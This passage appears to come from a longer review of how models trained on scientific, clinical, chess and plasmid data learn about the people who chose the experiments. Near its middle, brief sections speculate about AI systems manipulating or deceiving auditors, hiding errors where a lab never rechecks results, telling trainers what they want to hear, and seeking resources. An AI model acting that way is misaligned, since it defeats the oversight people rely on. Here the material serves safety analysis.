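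More recent data shows the same pattern. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) covers 297,861 participants in All of Us, a US health research program, of whom 11.1% developed functional impairment. Measurements of albumin, a blood protein, were missing for 32.1% of those who became impaired and 51.4% of those who did not. These figures imply that 14.9% of participants with an albumin measurement became impaired, compared with 7.2% of those without one. A predictor that uses only the overall rate has a loss of about 0.503 bits per participant, and adding whether albumin was measured reduces this by only about 0.011 bits.

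A good medical record can make many of a doctor's choices closer to ignorable. Valko and Hauskrecht (2026), in *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions*, examined the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients. Simple patterns, such as the last value of one test or the time since a previous test, often predicted doctors' orders well. If an order follows entirely from facts in the record, it adds no information for a model that already has those facts.

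A dataset alone may not show how much of a model's success comes from modeling patients' bodies and how much from modeling doctors' judgment. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tests that doctors order selectively, such as the test for lactate, which can indicate sepsis. Untested patients also have a lactate level, but nobody knows what it is. If doctors order the test because of signs related to lactate, the tested patients' levels are a poor guide to everyone else's.

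In one small example, Shahin and colleagues filled in the missing lactate levels in two ways that fit the recorded data equally well. The lactate level and the doctor's order together carried 0.247 bits of information about the patient's outcome with one method and 0.556 bits with the other. Analysts often enter a number such as −1 when there was no test. This makes the problem worse, because the column of test results then also shows whether a doctor ordered the test.

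Comparing hospitals doesn't settle the question either. Shahin and colleagues constructed an example in which 67.6% of patients with a high-risk flag die at one hospital and 77.3% at another. The hospitals might have different patients or provide different care. Both explanations fit the data exactly, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Tests that hospitals perform on every patient remove part of the problem, because doctors' suspicions don't determine which of those results exist.

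### What models of medical records learn

Generative models of medical records must predict doctors' decisions as well as patients' conditions. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of models called Comet on 115 billion events from the records of 118 million patients. Comet predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis, a drug order, a test result or the passage of time. Its loss therefore includes a choice term for the orders and a result term for the test values. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that sequences of medical events mix the progress of a disease with access to care, coding practices and clinicians' behavior.

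Delphi-2M, a model of more than 1,000 diseases, was trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. Their diagnoses came from hospitals, family doctors, registries and self-reports, but some participants lacked data from some of these sources. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) reports that the model learned these patterns of missing data. For diseases recorded only in hospital data, it predicted rates ten times higher on average for people who already had other hospital records than for people without any. For septicemia, a blood infection, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

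People with hospital records may really be sicker, but the paper attributes some of the difference to the incomplete data. When a model uses that part of the difference, it is closer to identifying the source of the data than to knowing how doctors think, since it is responding to which institution's records are present.

*TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model trained on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients had learned physiology or doctors' decisions. The model learned a good deal about what clinicians do. For example, when a patient's blood pressure first fell, it predicted whether a clinician would order a drug within an hour to raise it, scoring 0.935 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

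Lyu and colleagues then added made-up drug orders to patients' records and compared the model's forecasts with and without them. The model reproduced all four side effects they had chosen in advance. In patients with high potassium, adding insulin raised the predicted chance of low blood sugar by 3.1 percentage points, while the other drugs tested in these patients raised it by at most 0.6. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that shouldn't affect these measurements within hours, barely changed the forecasts. So the model had learned some pharmacology and didn't treat every order as a sign of illness. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so these effects are easier to separate from the reasons for the order.

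The model did much worse on the effects doctors order drugs to produce. Insulin lowers potassium, and adding it raised by 1.8 points the predicted chance that the next potassium reading would be below a threshold. Potassium chloride supplies potassium, yet adding it raised the same chance by 1.3 points. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure, but adding it lowered the predicted chance of an adequate blood pressure by 1.4 points.

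These errors make sense if the orders carry information about the patients. Doctors give norepinephrine when blood pressure is low and not recovering. A doctor who orders potassium chloride despite a high reading may have concluded that the reading was wrong, perhaps because blood cells had burst in the sample. Lyu and colleagues list this among the judgments that the records can omit. They also fitted a more conventional statistical model to the same kind of records. It predicted that norepinephrine would lower the chance of an adequate blood pressure by 14.7 points, and it also got the effect of insulin backwards, so the errors don't seem specific to one type of model.

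There is less evidence that the orders helped the model predict results. For patients who had received one of the treatments, adding the order to the record didn't improve the forecast of what happened next. The orders changed the predicted probabilities by only a few percentage points, so they couldn't have improved the forecast much. The analysis also counted only simulated futures that included another blood sugar measurement, so some of the apparent effects on blood sugar may have come from the orders changing who was measured again.

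A randomized trial measures the effect of an imposed treatment, so it provides another check. In the RECOVERY trial, COVID-19 patients on ventilators who were assigned the steroid dexamethasone died at 0.64 times the rate of those assigned usual care. When Lyu and colleagues imitated the trial using their model, the risk of death with the drug was 0.95 times the risk without it. This doesn't necessarily show that the model treated an order for the drug as a sign of illness, because no single order changed its predictions of death very much. The model also lacked COVID-19 test results.

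*FlatASCEND* (2026) describes another model of medical records that showed a similar split. Adding a steroid to a record moved predicted blood sugar in the right direction, and adding a diuretic did the same for potassium, but adding insulin moved blood sugar in the wrong direction. Shuffling the patients' histories roughly halved the two correct effects and hardly changed the incorrect one. The model had probably learned a general association between insulin and high blood sugar, rather than inferring what a doctor had noticed about a particular patient.

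### Publishing only the successes

Choosing which results to report is a second form of informative choice. It can occur even if nobody knew anything about the likely result when choosing the experiment. It violates Rubin's condition that data be missing at random, because whether a result is missing depends on the result itself.

Suppose two novices pick their experiments blindly and succeed half the time. One publishes everything. The other publishes every success but only a fifth of the failures, so 83% of the experiments they publish are successes. If each contributes half the records in a dataset, knowing whose record it is reduces uncertainty about the result by about 0.093 bits on average, roughly twice as much as in the example of the expert and the novice. Neither novice knows more chemistry than the other, so the reduction comes entirely from knowing their publishing habits.

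If both published only successes, a model could predict success every time without knowing anything about either person. Most reaction databases cover only reported successes, so a model may gain little from predicting who succeeds. It could still gain more from predicting the size of the yield, if laboratories differ in how high a yield must be before they publish it.

Selective reporting also makes a noninformative stopping rule informative. If a chemist repeats a reaction until it works and publishes every attempt, the stopping rule is noninformative. If the chemist publishes only the last attempt, the dataset shows one success in one try, no matter how many attempts failed before it.

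A model may not be able to tell skill from selective reporting. A novice who succeeds in 50% of experiments but publishes every success and only about 35% of failures has a published success rate of 74%, the same as an expert who publishes everything. A model minimizes its loss by making the same prediction for both. Assigning the experiments at random would reduce the expert's rate to 50%, but the novice's published rate would stay at 74% because the novice decides what to leave out after seeing the results.

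## What counts as a model of the people who chose

By a broad definition, even the list of 70 popular amines is a model of chemists, since it predicts what they do. A representation of how a particular chemist responds to bad news might reduce the loss less than the list does but be much more worrying.

In the conversation *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed rating human modeling on a scale from 0 to 10. Garrabrant thought that tools for inspecting a model might reveal little more than whether it shares mutual information with people. Neither measure specifies what kind of thing the model has learned, and even the list of amines shares mutual information with chemists.

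### Four things a predictor might learn

| What the model has learned | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Choice frequencies | 80% of records use magnesium sulfate | Its probabilities match the counts |
| Source | This record came from laboratory 12 | A simple classifier can read the laboratory from the model's internal state |
| Lasting traits | This chemist is skilled and works on antibiotics | After a few records from a chemist who was absent from training, it predicts the next ones better |
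| Beliefs and goals | This chemist thinks water ruined the last batch and wants a purer product | Its predictions stay accurate when the chemist's aims or knowledge change |

A model that matches the counts has learned at least the frequencies. To check whether it has learned more, researchers can compare its loss with that of a table of counts, or test it on choosers that such a table can't predict. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) does this with simulated players of rock-paper-scissors. Some always make the same move or draw their moves from one of 16 fixed distributions, so counting is enough to predict them. Others follow rules that depend on recent rounds. But a table with just three rows can predict a player who responds only to the opponent's last move, so a model can learn more than overall frequencies without learning much about the player.

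The classifier in the test for source is called a probe. Researchers train it on the numbers the model computes internally, and usually keep it too simple to do much processing of its own. They should also train a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, because some information about the source will survive any processing of the record. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by altering the relevant numbers and checking whether the predictions change.

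Recognizing a source doesn't help with a laboratory the model has never encountered, so the test for traits uses new choosers. Some chess models are built to adapt to new players. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that Maia4All first learns a set of typical players and can then adapt to an individual from as few as 800 positions, or about 20 games.

The test for beliefs and goals is the hardest to run on real data. Suppose a chemist has used the same catalyst for years and then reads that it contaminates the product. A model that has learned only the chemist's habits will predict the same catalyst again. A model of the chemist's beliefs and goals, given the same information, should predict the switch before it has seen the chemist make one. But if the training data contained many such warnings, the model could have simply learned that chemists tend to abandon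 a catalyst after one. The test therefore needs a change in beliefs or goals that is unlike those in the training data.

### Which hazards need which knowledge

A model can make a biased forecast just by counting an expert's results, for example by predicting 74% success for a reaction that works half the time when it is imposed rather than chosen by the expert. Knowing the source of the results is enough to identify someone.

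The other hazards come from *Thoughts on Human Models*. Audits could lose some independence even if a model has learned only how often chemists use each catalyst. Its proposals will tend to include the catalysts chemists favor, and a chemist who checks the proposals by eye may find them reassuringly familiar. A system that searches for whatever will win approval needs a model of how the auditors judge, and the auditors may not be the people who chose the experiments.

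Manipulation seems to need a model of beliefs and goals, because the system has to predict how people will respond to something new. Some milder cases don't need one. For example, if a laboratory never rechecks yields above 90%, a system could exploit that single habit to hide errors there. The hazards of reversed values and of threats require a system that both represents what people want and acts on it, and a predictor can represent a chemist's goals without pursuing them.

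The risks of mind crime and unexpected agents depend on how the model makes its predictions. A detailed simulation of a chemist's reasoning might be a morally relevant being or pursue goals, but a few numbers that indicate what the chemist is trying to make probably wouldn't.

### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

Biologists engineer plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, and share them through a repository called Addgene. They can usually build a plasmid for a given job in many ways. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* explains that an engineer's choice among these ways depends on training, experience, habits and available resources. Researchers have tried to use these choices to trace a plasmid to its maker, partly to deter misuse.

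In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) trained a neural network on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. It identified the right laboratory 48% of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right one 70% of the time. Often the laboratory could be identified only from a combination of choices that were each common on their own.

In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020) raised the accuracy to 70.1% across 1,314 categories, nearly all of them single laboratories. Their network received the DNA, broken into common fragments, and six simple facts such as the plasmid's antibiotic resistance. They kept plasmids known to derive from one another on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the network couldn't succeed just by matching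 relatives.

The data were then used in a public competition with 81,833 plasmids and 299 teams. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, report that the winning team named the right laboratory 81.9% of the time and included it in its ten guesses 94.9% of the time.

The team in third place used no neural network. It relied mainly on counts of short stretches of DNA and naive Bayes, which in its usual form keeps a separate tally for each laboratory and picks the laboratory whose tally fits best. The method's top-ten accuracy was close to that of the other winners, but its first guess was right much less often. The method took 0.66 hours on an ordinary processor, while similarly accurate neural networks took more than 40 hours on graphics processors. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using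 sequence alignment* describes another method, which lines up new sequences with known ones. Crook and colleagues report that it was right 76% of the time.

The third-place method is hard to classify as modeling either frequencies or the source. Each tally is only a frequency table, but a thousand of them together can identify a laboratory. A probe for identity would succeed on a system like this, even though it contains nothing resembling a person.

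It is similarly hard to tell whether a model has learned to recognize a source or the source's traits. Alley and colleagues also trained simple models to name a plasmid's country, and for plasmids from outside the United States they were right 75.8% of the time. Many laboratories share a country, so the models might also work on plasmids from laboratories that weren't in the training data. But the test plasmids came from laboratories that were in the training data, so a model could have recognized the laboratory and given its country. Testing the models on laboratories left out of training would show whether they can name the country without recognizing the laboratory.

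Camargo and Soares (2021), in *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, present a model that gives each laboratory a position in an abstract space, near the plasmids it made. The model had the right laboratory in its top ten 90% of the time. A position can serve as just a label for a laboratory, but if laboratories with similar habits end up close together, it also describes those habits.

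All of these systems were trained on plasmids labeled by laboratory. They show that the DNA contains information about the laboratory, but not that a model would pick it up while learning to predict DNA.

*PlasmidGPT* (2026) comes closer. Its developers trained a 110-million-parameter language model to generate plasmids, using 153,208 sequences from Addgene. They then used its internal representations to predict which laboratory a plasmid came from, with state-of-the-art results. The representations also revealed research topics across laboratories, similar to what a chemist would call favorite targets. But any representation that keeps enough detail about the DNA will also keep the laboratory's signature, so the result doesn't show that the model represents the laboratory as something distinct or uses it to predict the rest of a sequence.

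### Players' skill in a chess model

Chess is better evidence that a model can learn about people from prediction alone. The rules fix what each move does to the board, so the uncertainty in a game's moves comes from what the players choose. Predicting the moves therefore involves a large choice term and hardly any result term.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on the moves of 16 million games from the website Lichess, written as text. Their only task was to predict the next character. Karvonen didn't give them the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

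He then trained probes to estimate the rating of the player with the white pieces from the model's internal state between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 rating points, compared with 215 for a model with random internal numbers. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor method could get fairly close. He therefore tested whether probes could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, which is a clearer distinction. The probe on the larger model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the probe on its random counterpart.

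Karvonen also tested whether the model used this information. He averaged its internal state over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. Adding the difference to the model's internal state should make it play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting the difference should do the opposite. The larger model then played thousands of games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish.

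| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

These are win rates, with a draw counting as half a win. The model played much worse after random moves, probably because random openings look like the work of bad players, who usually keep playing badly. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. Adding skill recovered much of the lost performance. The model could already play better, but predicting weak moves lowered its loss.

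This is good evidence that predicting choices can lead a model to represent a lasting trait and use it, but it is less clear that the trait belongs to a player. Nobody chose the random moves, so the model may be representing something like "the moves so far have been bad", which predicts the next move nearly as well. Karvonen also held out games rather than players, and a test for traits would require players who were absent from the training data.

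A much simpler method can also estimate skill. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses a separate table-like model of move sequences for each skill group, and assigns a game to the group whose model gives the game's moves the highest probability.

A chess game also reveals more about its players than most scientific records reveal about the people who chose the experiments. By turn 25, each player has made about 25 choices. Karvonen avoided earlier turns because skill would be difficult to predict from them. A reaction record contains only a few choices, so a chemistry model would need several records from the same chemist, or very distinctive records, to learn as much about that chemist.

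### Simulating a weak player

Newer chess models tend to be less informative about whether a model can learn about players' skill from prediction alone, because their developers supply that information. For example, the Maia-3 model in *Chessformer* (2026) receives the players' ratings along with the position. These models can still help show what a representation of skill consists of.

A model that predicts a beginner's blunder might represent what the beginner fails to notice, which would be a model of the beginner's beliefs, or it might just choose worse moves. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined Maia-2, which predicts human chess moves from the position and the player's rating. They collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones.

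Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 features of the board, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating, so the model still represented the threats when it was simulating a weak player. They then retrained only the last layer, which converts the internal state into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still rose to 80.0% when they retrained the layer using only internal states from the highest rating. The model's internal state therefore contained the information needed for a good move even when it was simulating a beginner.

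This makes it hard to tell whether Maia-2 models a beginner's beliefs or only a trait. The model still represents the threat when it simulates a beginner. It might simply give known threats less influence over the move, which would require only a trait. But the probes tested for representations of what was on the board, and the model could also contain a separate representation of what the player has noticed. The natural test would be to specify in the input that this beginner has just been studying threats to the queen, but the only information Maia-2 receives about a player is a rating category.

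### Learning beliefs and goals from behavior

Simulations show that networks can learn to represent something like an agent's beliefs and goals by predicting its behavior. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict what artificial agents would do next from observations of them moving around small grids. The network had no access to the agents' rewards or identities. One part of it summarized an agent's past behavior and another its current mental state, but the researchers let training determine what each part represented.

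After a few observations of an unfamiliar agent, the network could infer the agent's goal. Some agents could see only part of the grid, so their information could be out of date, and the network implicitly learned that such agents can be wrong about the world. It passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to realize that Sally will look for a toy where she left it, not where Anne has since moved it.

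That nearly passes the test for beliefs and goals, but only with simple agents of the kinds the network had trained on. When an observer trained on one population of agents encountered another, its initial predictions also reflected the first population's habits. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) is more skeptical, citing evidence that standard networks have trouble representing false beliefs explicitly and suggesting that they may need built-in assumptions about rational action.

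*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a later, more general experiment, in which a model was trained to predict the behavior of agents pursuing a series of unlabeled subgoals in a grid. A probe could identify the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the model's early layers and about 50% from the middle onward. So the model had learned some information about the agents' goals, but a lot was still missing.

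Large language models provide weak evidence here because they learn from text full of people explaining their beliefs, but they do show how hard these tests are to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers found representations of characters' beliefs inside such models and changed the models' answers by altering those representations. The representations of other people's beliefs were sensitive to wording changes that shouldn't have mattered. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which studies how language models play against various opponents, warns that a model's stated prediction of an opponent's move may not be what caused the model's own move.

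### From a reward to a human model

The argument that predicting scientific data will produce models of people has four premises. The first is that information about the people who chose the experiments can lower the loss. The second is that the predictor learns this information during training. The third is that it stores the information as a model of people rather than as a shortcut. The fourth is that this model also works on people and situations outside the dataset.

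The calculations in the earlier sections support the first premise, with exceptions. A supervised model gains nothing from modeling the choosers if their choices were ignorable and they all measured and reported results in the same way. A model also needs only frequencies to predict isolated records that carry no clues to their origin.

Karvonen's chess model supports the second, at least where the data is plentiful. But in the DNA competition, about 2,400 of the 3,751 laboratories had deposited fewer than ten plasmids each. The organizers pooled these laboratories into one category because each provided so little data. A model trained to predict sequences would also have little data from which to learn about each of them.

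A bit saved by modeling the chemists lowers the loss as much as a bit saved by modeling nature, so a model with limited capacity may use some of it on the chemists. In the earlier example, telling the expert from the novice saved 0.045 bits per record. A rule about a rare catalyst that saves half a bit on 5% of records saves only 0.025 bits per record on average. If a model has room for only one of these, it gets a lower loss by learning to tell the expert from the novice.

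The third premise is the weakest. The DNA results show how well a system can identify sources by counting or matching fragments. Limited capacity gives some reason to go beyond counting and matching, because storing a separate entry for every source takes up space. Suppose 1,000 chemists have 20 habits each, and each habit takes 5 bits to store. Storing every chemist's habits separately takes 100,000 bits. If the chemists fall into eight types, and chemists of the same type have identical habits, the model needs 3 bits for each chemist's type and 800 bits for the habits of all eight types, or 3,800 bits in total.

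Traits then store the same information in far fewer bits. Beliefs and goals don't help further, because a small table can already list what each type of chemist does. They become worthwhile if chemists face a great many situations. With 100,000 situations in place of the 20 habits, the table would take 4 million bits, and storing what each type wants and working out the rest might take fewer. Training doesn't count these bits directly, but a model's limited size restricts how large a table it can store.

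Probes can't show which of these a model has done. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) explains why a simple probe should succeed if a model keeps track of something hidden. The best prediction of the next observation is an average over the hidden possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is, so a model that stores those weights makes them easy to read. This holds whether the hidden possibilities are laboratory numbers, levels of skill or goals. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* criticizes two industrial studies of video game players on related grounds, for not independently checking that their learned representations had the psychological meaning one might give them.

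Evidence for the fourth premise is mixed and comes mostly from artificial settings. In *Beyond Successful Play*, a language model trained against one kind of opponent in a hide-and-seek game scored 1.9 as the seeker and −14.7 as the hider when it played GPT-5.4, so what it had learned carried over poorly to the hider's role. Going from chemists' choices of reagents to what would deceive a safety auditor is a much bigger step, because those choices contain information about what chemists want from a reaction but little about what they will believe when someone lies to them.

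A model might learn to model the people who chose the experiments by combining clues. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, an essay about training AI systems to answer questions honestly, argues that human artifacts inevitably leak some information about how people think. A system could reuse that information to predict what its trainers want to hear. The essay says moderate leakage might be harmless, but expresses unease about any method whose safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from increasingly capable systems.

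### Whether stronger predictors turn to people

Someone could accept that today's scientific models learn only frequencies and shortcuts but still expect stronger ones to learn about people. They could argue that once a model has learned everything it can about nature, it has no other way to lower its loss.

Training doesn't follow that order. A model learns whatever lowers the loss most easily, and a reagent's popularity is among the easiest things to learn. There is also no sign that models have learned all the chemistry they can from chemistry data. Some of the loss that remains at the end will be noise, which no knowledge of nature or people can remove.

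As a model learns more about nature, knowing about the people who chose the experiments helps it with different predictions. As with the expert and the novice, once the model knows the hidden fact about the batch, the chemist's identity stops helping it predict the result and starts helping it predict the choice. Predicting a skilled person's choices requires some of the same skill, so knowing that a chemist wants a reaction that works is of little use to a model that doesn't know which reactions work. Stronger predictors may well have more reason to represent goals for the choice term, though not because they have run out of things to learn about nature.

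The experimental evidence is thin. In Karvonen's comparison of only two models, the larger was slightly better at representing skill (90.5% against 88.6%) and tracking the board (99.6% against 99.1%). In the grid experiment with subgoals, the probes got worse when the researchers trained the model for more than 100,000 steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that representations of belief become more reliable in larger language models, but those models also learn from human text.

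Shah had a different reason for expecting very capable systems to learn about people. In the conversation Bensinger published, Shah said a STEM AI seemed relatively safe while it was somewhat smarter than humans, but much more frightening as its intelligence increased without limit. If such a system had goals, it might seek resources, start learning about the world to get them, and find out about humans very quickly. That could happen even if its training had never rewarded it for learning about people.

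## Evidence from chemistry and materials science

Unlike chess games, chemistry data includes results that people don't choose, such as whether a molecule blocks a protein. It can therefore help show whether clues about people improve predictions of these results, and not only predictions of people's choices.

### Recognizing a chemist from a molecule

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) wondered whether a model could recognize who made a molecule. They trace the question to an experienced chemist who glanced at a panel of compounds and said, "that's a Stuart Schreiber molecule." A model that could do this might predict what a molecule does from who made it, without learning much chemistry. The paper's title refers to a horse that got sums right by watching its questioner.

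Blevins and Quigley took their data from ChEMBL, a public database of measurements of how molecules act on proteins, and kept the 1,815 authors who each had more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules. For each molecule, a classifier received a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones recording which small arrangements of atoms the molecule contains, and gave every author a probability. Many molecules in a paper are minor variations on one design, so Blevins and Quigley kept molecules with the same core of rings together, in either the training data or the test data.

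The classifier's first guess was right for 27% of the test molecules. Its top five guesses included a right answer 60% of the time, and its top ten 68%. A dummy model that used only how often each author appeared got its first guess right 0.03% of the time. Some authors were much easier to recognize than others. The easiest was Carrie Haskell-Luevano, who makes large ring-shaped molecules out of unusual amino acids. The classifier picked her first for 75.5% of her test molecules.

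A correct guess may not identify the chemist who designed the molecule, because papers list several authors, some of them biologists, and naming any of them counted as correct. Each label is a surname and initials, so a common one such as "liu w" may cover several people. The classifier may also recognize projects rather than personal styles, since two molecules from the same paper could be divided between the training and test sets if their cores differed.

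The log losses roughly measure how much information a molecule carries about its authors. Converted to bits, the dummy model's loss was 10.9 and the classifier's was 5.3, so the structure supplied about 5.6 of the 10.8 bits needed to pick one author out of 1,815. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so an ideal generative model given the author would need roughly 5.6 fewer bits to predict the molecule. In the drying-salt example, knowing the laboratory reduced the loss by only 0.24 bits. In both cases, a model can benefit only if it has clues to the source.

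### Predicting activity from authors

Blevins and Quigley then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein, meaning it has the measured effect at a concentration of one micromole per liter or less. About a quarter of the molecule-protein pairs were active. The model's only inputs were a code for the protein and the 1,815 author probabilities from the first classifier.

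Knowing the authors could help a model predict results here, because authors have reasons for what they test. Suppose a laboratory designs drugs to block one protein and tests them on a second protein only to check that they don't affect it. Its molecules will usually be active against the first and inactive against the second, so a model that recognizes the laboratory can often guess the result. The laboratory's choice of what to make and test gives information about the result, like the expert's choice between options A and B.

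The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly picked active pair than to a randomly picked inactive one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model whose probabilities are all too high can have a good AUROC and a poor log loss. Blevins and Quigley also reported average precision, which gives more credit for ranking active pairs at the very top. Guessing gets about 0.25 because a quarter of the pairs are active.

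| What the model received | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful (random guessing) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Structure and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, structure and protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The model with author probabilities ranked the active pair higher about 65% of the time, almost exactly as often as the model with the structure. Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model could get much of its apparent skill on this kind of data by learning which authors work on which proteins.

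### What the author probabilities contain

But the author probabilities are computed from the molecule's structure. They indicate which authors' molecules a new molecule resembles, so they also describe its chemistry. To check how much structural information they retain, Blevins and Quigley trained simple probes to recover individual entries of a molecule's fingerprint from its author probabilities. The median AUROC was about 0.9, so the second model had a good deal of structural information in another form.

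If a new molecule resembles the work of a laboratory that studies opioid receptors, the model may predict that it binds to those receptors because it has learned to link the molecule to the laboratory and the laboratory to what it looks for. Or it may have learned that molecules with this shape bind to opioid receptors, whoever makes them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. One useful control would replace the authors with 1,815 groups of similar molecules, formed without regard to who made them. If the second model did just as well with those groups, there would be no reason to think that information about the authors had improved its predictions. Another control would supply the real authors' names instead of the probabilities, because a name isn't computed from the molecule.

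Even if recognizing authors does help, the experiment shows only that this shortcut is available. A model that receives the structure could take the shortcut or learn how structure affects activity, and no one could tell which from its score. Blevins and Quigley recommend testing models on authors absent from the training data, but they didn't run that test.

Both scores are also low. A structure-based model that ranks pairs correctly 66% of the time hasn't learned much about how structure affects activity, so matching it is not very hard. A better model might score much higher than any model that uses only author probabilities. The scores also varied between the five random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 0.065, far larger than the 0.004 difference between the two models.

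It is also unclear how much the protein code contributed by itself. Some proteins have a larger share of active molecules than others, so a model could do better than chance by learning those shares. The paper's table of results lists the protein code as an input to the molecular-weight model, but its appendix lists only the weight. If the appendix is right, none of the models shows how well the protein code predicts activity without author information.

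Blevins and Quigley founded Leash Bio, a company that uses machine learning to discover drugs, according to Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat*. They therefore have a commercial interest in how people judge such models, but they released their code and processed data for others to check.

### The same test on materials

*Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) applied a similar two-stage test to five materials datasets. One model used a material's chemical description to predict who reported it, in which journal and in what year. A second model then predicted a property of the material from those predictions alone.

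The results varied widely. Publication details predicted the color of light from emitters used in some light-emitting displays better than a simple average did, but not as well as the chemical description. They predicted battery capacity no better than the average. When used to predict whether a metal-organic framework (a porous crystal of metal and organic parts) survives the removal of its solvent, they gave the correct answer 65.5% of the time, above the baseline but below the chemical model.

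The most striking results came from predicting whether a material was in the top 10% of its dataset, a task on which a model that always answered "no" would be right about 90% of the time. For the efficiency of perovskite solar cells, the publication details gave an accuracy of 0.900 and the chemical description gave 0.899, so this result gives no evidence that either model learned anything useful. For the heat resistance of metal-organic frameworks, the figures were 0.901 and 0.923. Jablonka's baseline guessed "yes" at random for a tenth of the materials, which gives an accuracy of only about 0.82 and makes the other models look better. Jablonka notes that the effects depend on the measure, and that for heat resistance the effect shrinks or disappears under other measures.

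The light emitters provide better evidence, even though the effect was smaller. In that experiment, Jablonka also tried the real authors, journals and years, and they worked about as well as the predicted ones. The real details aren't computed from the molecule, which answers part of the objection to the ChEMBL experiment. But they could still work by indicating which family of molecules a paper was about, since a random split can put materials from one paper in both the training and test data.

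### Popular reaction conditions

The activity studies concern the result term. Other researchers have trained models to predict what chemists do, and then asked whether the predictions also make good recommendations.

Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, studied the Suzuki coupling, a reaction in which palladium helps join two ring-shaped pieces. They collected 16,748 examples from the literature and sorted the bases and solvents into classes. Their models had to predict which classes chemists had used for a given pair of starting materials. They compared the models with a baseline that always guessed the most popular class.

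| What the model had to name | Most popular choice | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Base, from 7 classes | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| Solvent, from 6 classes | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| Solvent, from 13 classes | 29.7% | 43.3% |
| Base and solvent together | 25.1% | 39.6% |

Beker and colleagues conclude that the models did not do significantly better than guessing the most popular conditions. This is reasonable for bases but understates the results for solvents, where the best model's first guess was right 22 percentage points more often than the most popular choice. With three guesses and six solvent classes, the difference shrank to about 6 points.

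The models had therefore learned something about which solvents go with which starting materials. They might have learned chemistry, since some molecules dissolve better in some solvents, but they might also have learned to identify the source paper. The test reactions were a random fifth of the collection, so one paper's reactions could appear in both training and testing, and a model could recognize the paper's starting materials and predict the solvent it used. The model with the best score used molecular fingerprints, which are good for spotting similar molecules. Models that used general chemical properties reached only 42.6% with six solvent classes.

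Either way, these scores measure agreement with chemists. To test whether the models could identify which conditions work better, Beker and colleagues found 316 pairs of reactions with the same starting materials but different conditions, and with yields more than 10 percentage points apart. Picking the more popular conditions identified the higher yield in 43.7% of the pairs. Three published models identified it in 35.4%, 47.0% and 51.3% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

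Selective publication is one possible reason the popular conditions lost more often than they won. Chemists who try unusual conditions on a known reaction have more reason to publish if the yield goes up. The comparison would then reflect what people report as well as what works.

The models predicted the yields themselves little better than a constant guess of 77%, which was off by an average of 16.3 percentage points. The best model Beker and colleagues designed was off by 15.6, and Yield-BERT, a published model, was off by 14.1. Yield-BERT had earlier been off by only 8.1 on 5,760 reactions in which chemists systematically varied the conditions, but that task was easier because all the reactions made the same product.

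Beker and colleagues blame human factors that are missing from the data. Chemists often look up a reaction and copy the most common conditions, or use whatever is in the laboratory. If nobody reported a solvent for some pair of starting materials, it may have failed or nobody may have tried it, and a better model can't determine which. One of their models included a correction for this, but it was no more accurate than the others.

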